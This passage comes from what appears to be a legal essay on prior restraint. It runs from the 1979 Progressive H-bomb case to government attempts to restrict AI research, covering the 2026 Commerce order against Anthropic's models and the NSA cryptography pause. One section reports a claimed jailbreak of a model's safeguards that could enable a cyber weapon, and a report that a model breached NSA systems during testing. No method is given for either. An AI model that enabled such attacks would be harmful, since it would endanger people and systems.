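Morland argues that the government's witnesses were wrong, because more than two decades later the world still had the same five acknowledged thermonuclear powers. He also cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first told him that millions would suffer and later wrote that ending the mystery had made weapons design less attractive to talented scientists. Morland's count leaves out India, which claimed a thermonuclear test in 1998 that many experts doubt, and it predates North Korea's claim in 2017. Neither claim is evidence that his article helped anyone. The record counts against Warren's finding that publication *will* do immediate damage, but a prediction that it *might* shorten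 some country's work could have been reasonable and still not come true.

Some of the defence witnesses continued to criticise the ruling. Postol and the three Argonne physicists who had signed the joint statement turned their case into a book, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). Entin (1980) called the decision a "Faustian Bargain" in the subtitle of his law review note, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The best reply from the ruling's defenders is still Jeffries's 1983 point that punishment after publication cannot make the information secret again.

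### Its weight as precedent

Warren believed that he was issuing the first restraint of its kind in American history. The 1971 restraints on the *New York Times* had only delayed publication while judges considered the case. Warren was the first to examine the government's evidence and find that it justified an injunction against the press on national security grounds.

His ruling still binds no other court, because a federal trial judge's opinion does not bind even other judges in the same district. He also decided only whether the government was likely to win, based on written statements and before any trial. The Supreme Court's July decision dealt with the timetable and did not consider whether the injunction was constitutional. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that the appeals court vacated (cancelled) the injunction. The published entry from that court, the U.S. Court of Appeals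 for the Seventh Circuit, is *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1. It contains only the word "DISMISSED" and no opinion.

The ruling is a precedent only in the sense that a judge may find it persuasive, though the First Amendment Encyclopedia describes it as a continuing precedent for decisions about classified information. Lawyers still consult it when they ask how a court would treat leaked technical secrets, because there are few other examples. The criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act also went untested, because the Justice Department announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone over the disclosures.

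## Whether the government needs a statute to sue

The Atomic Energy Act let the Attorney General ask a court to stop the hydrogen bomb article. No comparable act covers new ways to break encryption or remove an AI model's safeguards, so the government would first have to establish that it could sue to stop an article on either subject. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the President's responsibility for national security is enough authority for such a suit or whether Congress must first authorise it.

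The government can easily get into court, because a general statute lets federal trial courts hear civil cases that the United States brings. Warren cited that statute in 1979 alongside the Atomic Energy Act. But a plaintiff also needs a legal right to the order it wants. A landlord suing to evict somebody can rely on a lease, and a company suing over a leaked recipe can rely on trade secrets law. It is not obvious what the government can rely on when an author has discovered something independently, signed no secrecy agreement and broken no law.

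### The argument for inherent authority

The best precedent for a suit without a statute is *In re Debs* (1895). During the Pullman railway strike of 1894, the government obtained an injunction against the union leader Eugene Debs, who went to jail for disobeying it. The Supreme Court upheld the order without relying on any statute that expressly allowed the suit. It reasoned that the government could ask its own courts to clear obstructions from the railways and the mail.

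In the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision, Chief Justice Burger drew an analogy to the Court's own secrecy. No statute expressly lets the Court keep its deliberations secret, yet he had little doubt that it could protect them by "whatever judicial measures may be required." The comparison is fair for a government's own papers, but it doesn't extend well to a discovery made by someone outside the government.

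The government may also need to sue before Congress can pass a statute. Suppose a graduate student announces on Friday that on Monday she will post instructions for disabling the power grid. Congress will not pass a law by then, and it seems absurd for a judge who is certain that people will die to refuse to block publication only because no statute mentions power grids.

### The argument for waiting for Congress

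Justice Harlan's first question in 1971 was whether the Attorney General had authority to bring the suits. He compared *Debs* with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) and left the question unanswered. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorized President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have generally followed, that a President's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed.

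White and Marshall both cited *Youngstown* in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision. White found that Congress had dealt with harmful disclosures at length and had chosen criminal penalties. It had "not, however, authorized the injunctive remedy against threatened publication." He noted that Congress does authorise some orders that restrict speech. The National Labor Relations Board can order an employer to stop threatening workers, and a copyright owner can stop a newspaper from printing a copied work. White thought these orders were quite different from a government suit to suppress news about the government.

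Marshall objected to what he called "government by injunction". Officials might find it easier to persuade one judge to issue an order, and then punish disobedience as contempt, than to persuade Congress to pass a law and a jury to convict. He also relied on two old rules, that courts do not issue useless injunctions and do not ordinarily use them to forbid conduct that is already a crime. The government therefore had to show that an injunction would add something to its existing powers, but it had not discussed in its brief whether a crime was likely.

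Marshall's argument is less convincing for a new kind of hazardous finding. The proposals that Congress rejected in 1917 and 1957 concerned defence information and classified information. Those votes are weak evidence of what Congress thinks about a private researcher who discovers a flaw in commercial software. A suit over such a finding would therefore probably fall into Jackson's uncertain middle category. An injunction would also offer protection that a criminal penalty does not, because a conviction after publication cannot make a method secret again.

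Stewart's reasoning is harder for the government to overcome. He thought the administration was asking judges to do a job the Constitution had given to the executive, which had its own regulations for keeping secrets. Officials can respond to a leak by tightening the rules on who may read and copy such documents, but they have no such control over a discovery made in a private laboratory, and the power Stewart described does not obviously extend to it.

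The argument for requiring a statute is strongest when officials have known about a field of research for years and could have asked Congress for a law. Authors would also know from a statute, before they start work, which subjects are forbidden. Without one, they might find out only when the government sues.

### Warren's fallback

In his fifth conclusion of law, Warren wrote that an injunction "would be warranted even in the absence of statutory authorization". He cited Stewart's 1971 opinion and *Near*, but neither supports him well. Stewart's formula gives nobody a right to sue. In *Near*, Minnesota was acting under a statute. Hughes wrote in that case that "a government" might stop the publication of sailing dates, but he did not discuss whether it would need a statute to do so.

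Warren also had a statute, so he did not need to decide what he would have done without one. A government lawyer could quote the passage today, but a judge would have little reason to follow it.

### The Espionage Act

Without a statute like the Atomic Energy Act, the government would look for a criminal law that the author was about to break. The provision at issue in 1971, section 793(e) of the federal criminal code, applies to people with "unauthorized possession" of documents or information about the national defence. It forbids them to communicate such material, or to keep it and fail to deliver it to an official entitled to it.

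In the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision, the justices disagreed about whether section 793 applies to newspapers. Douglas agreed with Judge Gurfein that the section does not cover publishing, and added that the 1950 act amending it disclaimed any purpose of creating "military or civilian censorship". White replied, in effect, that whether "communicates" includes publishing might not matter, because a newspaper could break the law merely by keeping the documents.

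Section 793(e) is a poor fit for a private AI finding, whether or not it applies to newspapers. Its language about possession and delivery implies that someone else has a better claim to the information. A researcher who uses her own computer to find a flaw has not taken information from anyone, and there is no official she must return it to.

The phrase "national defense" is broad, but an appeals court limited it in *United States v. Heine* (1945). Edmund Heine had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for a German company, using sources such as magazines, catalogues and conversations. The court reversed his Espionage Act conviction because the armed forces had never tried to keep that material secret. The statute is arguably even less likely to cover a finding that the government has never held, although the facts in *Heine* were already in circulation, unlike a new attack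 finding.

Section 798 comes closer. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully publish classified information about "any code, cipher, or cryptographic system of the United States or any foreign government". The section also covers communications intelligence, meaning the interception of messages and what agencies learn from it. The maximum sentence is ten years, and prosecutors in a publishing case need not prove intent to harm the country. The ban remains in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of classified information*, current through Public Law 119-99.

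If an AI system finds a weakness in a cipher that both banks and federal agencies use, the government could argue that the cipher is a system "of the United States" because its agencies rely on it. The author would answer that a public standard belongs to no government. The government would also have to prove that the weakness was classified when the author published it. The U.S. Code defines classified information for this section as information that an agency has "specifically designated" for restricted distribution for national security reasons. The definition does not require the government to own the information or to have produced it.

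An aggressive lawyer could therefore argue that the National Security Agency (NSA) need only write to the author, designate the finding and warn that publication is now a crime. This is probably the government's best argument under existing law, but it has serious problems. The congressional reports that White quoted in 1971 described a narrow law about the codes that "this Nation" uses and its methods of breaking foreign ones. Courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and the President's rules on classification limit what an agency can classify.

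### Who can classify a private discovery

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set out those rules. They still governed Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information in August 2026, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification.

Many AI findings would meet most of the order's conditions. Its list of subjects includes cryptology, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems. An official must expect that disclosure "reasonably could" damage national security, a far easier standard to meet than Stewart's "surely". But the information must also be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. Obama also barred the classification of basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security".

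Under the rule about ownership and control, whether an AI company's findings can be classified depends on who the work is for. If a company finds an attack while testing a military network under contract, the Defense Department can classify the result. The order requires contractors, licensees and grantees to protect anything they produce that they believe should be classified, and to send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. If the company finds the same attack on its own time and money, the order gives agencies no power over it.

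It makes little difference whether the company tells the government what it has found. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three AI companies told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The agency could classify its own assessment of that work, but hearing about the results does not give it control over the companies' copies.

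*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a December 2026 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who described draft rules the NSA has considered for AI companies. The NSA might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or how anyone would impose them.

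Security clearances would matter more than a first look, because people who receive them normally sign secrecy agreements. The government could then sue an employee for breaking the agreement, as it sued John Bolton over his memoir, without relying on inherent authority over people who have signed nothing. But it would still need a legal basis for making clearances compulsory, and it would have no agreement to enforce against someone who refused one.

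### Patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private discoveries. The patent office shows certain applications to defence agencies, and if an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the head of the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent claim and go to prison for up to two years, while one who complies can seek compensation.

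In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. The government withdrew the order after protests. If Davida had published his design without applying for a patent, the Invention Secrecy Act would have given officials no power to stop him.

This leaves a large gap for AI findings, because nobody needs a patent to post a paper and an abstract mathematical result does not qualify for one. The act mainly affects inventors who want exclusive commercial rights, but a researcher warning the public about a flaw usually wants people to use the information freely.

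### Proposals to make AI research secret

Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* points out that the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule may well cover some AI results. If a chatbot generated a correct warhead design, the design would be Restricted Data even if no human had ever seen it. A method for improving chatbots' reasoning would not be Restricted Data, although it might help someone get the design.

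Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a broader approach that would let agencies classify AI research itself, including work done outside government. They model it on the Atomic Energy Act and compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They also recall that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld results before the government required it. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists rejected graphite because of faulty measurements and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

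The graphite example is good evidence that withholding a single measurement can slow a rival. But the physicists chose to withhold theirs, so the example does not show that compulsory secrecy would work as well. Their success also depended on the Germans getting the measurement wrong, and nobody can count on such an error when many laboratories are running similar experiments.

Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. They rely partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. They also acknowledge that using such a law to stop publication would be a "classic prior restraint", and that to defend it the government might have to convince a court that misaligned AI poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

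Congress does not appear to have created such a category, and the best-known proposals of 2026 had other aims:

- A July House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- The ATOMIC Act would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for nuclear risks, such as generating sensitive nuclear information, as Rep. Sara Jacobs's office's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) explains.
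- A June discussion draft, Rep. Obernolte's office's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), includes a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open-source software.

In his executive order of June 2, President Trump asked developers to share certain new models with the government before release, but McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes the sharing as voluntary. Testing a model or switching it off also differs from forbidding someone to describe how it works.

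### What an act of Congress would change

A statute authorising injunctions would answer Marshall's objection and most of White's. The government would no longer have to argue from *Debs*, and its suit would fall into the category in which Jackson considered presidential power strongest. Congress could also decide which officials may sue, which findings the law covers, and how quickly a judge must hold a full hearing.

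The definition would be hard to write. Restricted Data is a broad category, but most physicists know whether they are working on a warhead design. AI research has no such boundary, because a training method that makes a model better at attacking computers may also make it better at reading X-rays. Restricting the method would therefore restrict much harmless work, but a law limited to known attacks would not cover new ones.

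White also wanted legislation based on Congress's "own investigations and findings". Judges give such findings some weight. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court relied partly on them when it let the government punish people for training and advising designated terrorist groups, even on peaceful methods. But in *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), it overturned a newspaper's conviction for reporting a confidential inquiry into a judge, and held that a legislature's view of the danger "cannot limit judicial inquiry" into First Amendment rights. Both cases concerned punishment, and the presumption against an injunction is heavier than the one against punishment. Even if Congress found that some AI research is dangerous, that would not settle whether a particular paper tells attackers anything new.

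Congress could not lower the constitutional standard, because an ordinary statute cannot override the First Amendment. In *Near*, the Supreme Court struck down the Minnesota law that authorised the injunction. In the Court's 1971 decision, however, White wrote that the government had not met its burden "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". The better reading is that a statute would remove the objection that Congress had not authorised the suit, but not the constitutional objection. A government lawyer could still take White's words as a hint that a statute would make the burden lighter. Stewart, whose opinion White joined, wrote in the same case that even if Congress authorised such suits, judges would still have to decide whether the law was constitutional and whether it applied to the facts.

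## Licences and government requests that hold back publication

A government that cannot get an injunction to stop publication of a finding can still require authors to get a licence before they publish, or ask them to hold back. Courts treat a licence requirement for speech as a prior restraint even if officials approve almost everything, because nobody may speak until an official agrees. A request leaves the author free to refuse, so it raises a constitutional problem only if officials back it with a threat.

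### What a licensing scheme needs

Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

The Court allowed states to review films in advance but required procedural safeguards. The censor must, within a short period fixed by law, either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film, and must prove there that the Constitution does not protect it. Until the judge rules, any restraint may only preserve the existing position, and only for the shortest practical time. The judge must decide promptly. Maryland had left it to the exhibitor to sue and had set no deadline for a ruling. In an earlier dispute, the first judicial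 decision took four months and the film's final clearance on appeal took six.

The law must also specify what officials may refuse. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks largely at will. A mayor with that power could reject a newspaper for its criticism without admitting that was the reason.

Freedman won even though he had never applied for a licence. The collateral bar rule, under which the Birmingham marchers lost in *Walker*, does not apply to licensing laws. A researcher who publishes without a required licence could therefore challenge the requirement at her trial, though she could go to prison if the court upheld it.

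*Freedman*'s safeguards are procedural and do not set how dangerous a finding must be before a court may stop its publication. Maryland's censors were looking mainly for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, so a judge had some idea what the state had to prove. No comparable category of unprotected speech covers true technical results. A judge who held a prompt hearing on a paper about encryption would still have to choose between Stewart's harm test and strict scrutiny.

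### The Justice Department's opinion of 1978

Government lawyers applied these rules to cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, in the 1970s. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) required a licence to export weapons and related technical data. They classed cryptographic equipment as a weapon, and telling a foreigner about it could count as exporting. In 1977 a National Security Agency employee wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, warning that a coming conference might break ITAR. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented two graduate students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyer worried that the students could be prosecuted.

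President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department whether the rules were constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, replied on May 11, 1978. Its reply, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, concluded that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint "without meaningful safeguards" and therefore unconstitutional. In a later memorandum, the office explained that "public" cryptography meant ideas that private scientists and mathematicians had developed "independent of government supervision or support".

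The opinion suggested that officials might lawfully review cryptographic work before publication if the rules had precise guidelines and adequate procedural safeguards, much as *Freedman* allowed states to review films.

The same office returned to the question in 1981, when the State Department proposed new rules. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the office distinguished people working with foreign enterprises from people who had no such connection but had reason to believe that a foreigner might take their data abroad and use it to make arms. It considered the licence requirement presumptively unconstitutional for the second group. It also thought that the State Department should narrow the rules itself rather than wait for a court to do so.

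These opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind judges. A court came closest to adopting their reasoning in 1999, when a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the export rules, by then under the Commerce Department, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. An application could go to the President with no deadline for an answer, and an author could not take a refusal to court. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

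Current export regulations mostly exclude information that its author makes freely available to the public. A researcher can therefore post a paper on a new attack without an export licence, but she might need one to discuss an unpublished version with a foreign colleague.

### When a request becomes a threat

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books. The commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, including the novel *Peyton Place*. In its letters, it thanked him in advance for cooperating and reminded him that it recommended obscenity prosecutions. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer visited him to ask what action he had taken. He stopped selling the books and returned his unsold copies.

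Rhode Island argued that the commission had only given advice, which the distributor was free to ignore. The Supreme Court found that, in practice, the scheme was a system of informal censorship. It reasoned that the distributor's compliance was not voluntary, because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The scheme was worse than formal licensing in one respect, because no judge reviewed the lists and publishers had no notice before their books were listed. But the Court accepted that officials may sometimes consult a distributor privately if they genuinely want to help him obey the law.

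The Court restated the rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, who headed the New York agency that regulates insurers, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. According to the NRA's complaint, she told them that she would be less interested in pursuing Lloyd's technical violations in New York if it stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed.

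The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim. Officials may criticise a group as forcefully as they like and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use the power of their office to coerce a private company into suppressing speech for them. Courts ask whether the official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action. They consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. An offer of leniency can also count as a threat, because it implies harsher treatment if the listener refuses.

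*Vullo* decided whether the NRA had alleged enough to sue, not whether its account was true. In 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. The case also concerned political advocacy that an official disliked, whereas a request to keep a cipher's weakness quiet is based on what attackers could do with the information. That difference would not make a threat lawful, since the commission in *Bantam Books* also objected to what books contained, whatever their authors believed.

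### The order against Fable and Mythos

On the evening of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the letter, which ordered the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "by any foreign national", including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

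The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks the government most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reaches the same conclusion. Under that act, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity, and the requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security called the breadth of the June order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

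The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* reported that Anthropic also said the letter did not specify the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. The article linked the order to a security test of Mythos on June 11.

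Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30, after eighteen days. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's account of the terms, under which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Rinehart considers this an "ad hoc licensing regime", in which officials devise the standards in secret and companies have less and less room to contest the government's judgment.

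If the First Amendment protects access to a model, which is disputed, the June order would have failed *Freedman* on every point. The government never went to court, set no deadline for its decision, and published no standard for getting a licence. The export statute also exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary judicial review, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The order was less directly connected to publication, because it restricted the use of a product and, as Anthropic described it, did not stop anyone from explaining the jailbreak in a paper. Still, a company that wanted to publish something else against the government's wishes would remember how quickly Commerce had acted.

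### The cryptography pause

Six months later, reports emerged of a request with no published order behind it. The companies had already told the NSA about their progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, though the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat in a separate notice that day.

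The *New York Times* reported the next day that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The NSA had made the request several weeks earlier. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

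In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement does not mention a pause or a request for one. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

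VandeHei reported on December 6 that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The same day, two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request (published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. The agency had also shared with the companies its draft rules, which covered clearances and a first look at findings.

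The NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It described its work with the companies as protecting them from foreign spies while advancing research that improves national security. In the quoted passages, the agency does not say whether it asked anyone to pause, and it could sincerely believe that a pause in one field does not slow technology as a whole.

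### What evidence would show coercion

None of these accounts describes a threat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The companies also had their own reasons to be careful, since their customers and systems rely on the encryption in question. If officials explained the danger and the companies agreed, *Vullo* permits what happened.

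The companies' agreement does not settle the matter, because the distributor in *Bantam Books* also cooperated. The government has a great deal of power over AI companies. The Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's best models in June. An executive order earlier that month had set up classified testing of advanced models, and *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, notes that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". An agency with that much influence over a company's next product may be able to secure its cooperation without an explicit threat.

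The best evidence would be the request itself, or notes of the call if it was made by phone. A judge would want to know whether officials mentioned export controls, contracts or the approval of a coming model, and whether they presented the draft rules as the consequence of refusing. Internal emails could show whether a company's managers were persuaded by the danger or afraid to refuse. The treatment of a company that did refuse would also help. If a laboratory published anyway and its next release went ahead as planned, the request looks like persuasion, but it looks much more like Vullo's offer to Lloyd's if officials suddenly found problems with that release.

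On the public evidence, the request may have been entirely lawful. The power behind it is well documented, but power is only one of the four considerations in *Vullo*, and published accounts give almost no information about the other three.

Even if a threat were proved, the government could argue that it was restraining conduct and not speech. It reportedly asked the companies to stop looking for weaknesses, a step before publication, and its lawyers would say that running a model on a mathematical problem is conduct. The distinction matters less for the methods the companies had already found by early December, because the government could then restrain only their disclosure.

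### The voluntary review around 1980

The NSA had tried a more open arrangement before. In the late 1970s its director, Bobby Inman, worried that academic cryptographers would publish work that helped foreign governments protect their messages or read American ones. He wanted legal power to restrain such papers, but he also asked universities to discuss the problem. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group made up of academics and an NSA representative.

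In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send the NSA their manuscripts and the agency would explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee could consider disputes, but authors and journals could still publish regardless of its advice. George Davida, who had received the secrecy order on his encryption device three years earlier, belonged to the group and dissented. He thought the restraints were unnecessary and would damage research. Many cryptographers did send in papers, and the agency seldom asked for changes.

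The reported pause of 2026 differs from this review in ways that bear on coercion. Under the review, the group published its terms, so any author could see that refusal was allowed. The agency saw finished papers and did not ask anyone to stop work. Most of the authors were professors who did not depend on the agency's approval for their livelihoods, though this independence was not always clear. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, learned that the NSA wanted to fund part of a grant he had sought from the National Science Foundation. He objected because he feared the agency would gain control over his results.

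Companies were easier to persuade than professors to withhold research. In 1989 Xerox submitted for review a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. A reviewer then gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year, apparently without legal trouble for anyone. No court considered whether the NSA's request was proper.

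### Why agreement leaves no ruling

A company that agrees to a government request to hold back publication has no dispute for a federal court to decide. *The Progressive* also received a request about its hydrogen bomb article, and a judge wrote an opinion only because the editors refused.

If a company accepts a government request, other people might still sue over it. In *Bantam Books*, the commission pressured the distributor, but the publishers brought the case. The commission's lists named their books, and the distributor had clearly acted because of the lists. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away social media users who said federal officials had pressured platforms into removing their posts. The users could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused particular removals or would cause more. A cryptographer at an AI company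 would face the same difficulty, because the First Amendment does not restrict private employers and the company may tell its staff not to publish for any reason it likes.

Outsiders have even less information. One of Reuters's two sources said that officials might classify some foreign cryptographers' work and then bar those cryptographers from reading it. But a scientist who does not know what an agency said to a company can hardly claim in court that it was a threat, and officials could invoke state secrets to resist disclosing the conversation.

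The government can also end a dispute by backing down. It withdrew Davida's secrecy order, relaxed the encryption rules before the Ninth Circuit could rehear Bernstein's case, and lifted the June order after eighteen days. Each author or company got most of what it wanted, but the next one had no precedent to cite. A formal rule requiring security clearances for cryptography research would change this, because it would have a text, a legal basis and a penalty that any researcher it covered could challenge in court.

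## Whether papers, code and model weights count as speech

A researcher who challenged such a rule, or fought an injunction, would first have to show that it restricted speech, because the heavy presumption against prior restraint applies only to speech. A judge can order a company to stop selling a dangerous heater without considering Stewart's harm test. Lawyers call this question coverage (whether the First Amendment applies at all) and distinguish it from protection (whether the speaker wins). An author can release a finding as a paper, source code, a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break into a system), model weights, or access to a running model, but coverage is clear only for the paper.

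### Papers

Scientific writing is speech, even when its subject is dangerous. Judge Warren accepted that his order against the hydrogen bomb article curtailed First Amendment rights, and the government has seldom denied that the First Amendment covers scientific papers.

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a paper and in source code, and later wrote English instructions for programming a computer to use it. In the 1990s, the State Department told him that he needed an export licence for all three. After he sued, the department dropped its claim over the paper but not over the instructions. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, considered the instructions "nearer the heartland of the First Amendment" than the code, since they were essentially the code in English.

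Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research but think that research in a commercial setting might count as a less protected form of speech. That seems doubtful for a published paper. Commercial speech mainly covers advertising and other offers to do business, and a paper on a flaw in a cipher doesn't offer anything for sale.

Some courts have treated aeronautical charts as products and held their publishers liable for errors. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who had relied on its mushroom guide and eaten poisonous ones. It contrasted the guide with the charts, which it called "highly technical tools" and compared to a compass. A government lawyer could argue that a page of exact settings for an attack is like a chart. But the chart cases concerned compensation for mistakes, so they give little support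 to an order suppressing information because it is accurate.

### Source code in *Bernstein*

Source code is the text of a program, written in a language such as C that trained people can read. A program called a compiler must translate it into object code, a long string of ones and zeros, before a computer can run it.

Two of the three judges on Bernstein's Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression. Judge Fletcher compared it to an economist's graphs or a mathematician's equations. Cryptographers had explained in sworn statements that code describes a method more exactly than English can, and lets colleagues build a working version and test its security. Bernstein was also making a political point about the export rules, which covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn data into a short value that nobody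 can easily reverse. He thought the distinction absurd because his program, Snuffle, showed how to build an encryption system around such a function. His code left out the hash function and could not encrypt anything as submitted.

The government argued that source code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a machine without telling the user anything. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot use source code directly, and that "one drop" of functionality should not cancel constitutional protection. She predicted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and saw no reason why that should give officials power over speech. People can now get working code by describing a program to an AI system in plain English, so a rule that removed protection from anything useful to a machine would also remove it from much ordinary prose.

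Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, called encryption source code a "building tool" and argued that most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret, not to discuss how it works. He accepted that Bernstein himself might use code expressively and could bring a claim on that basis, but he did not think this justified striking down the rules for everyone. Nelson was probably right about most users, though Fletcher pointed out that the government had offered no evidence to rebut Bernstein's.

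The ruling is not binding precedent, because Hug (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* pending a rehearing that never took place. The panel also did not apply Stewart's harm test, because the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security. Fletcher ruled only on the licensing scheme and added that much software is surely not expressive.

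### *Junger* and *Corley*

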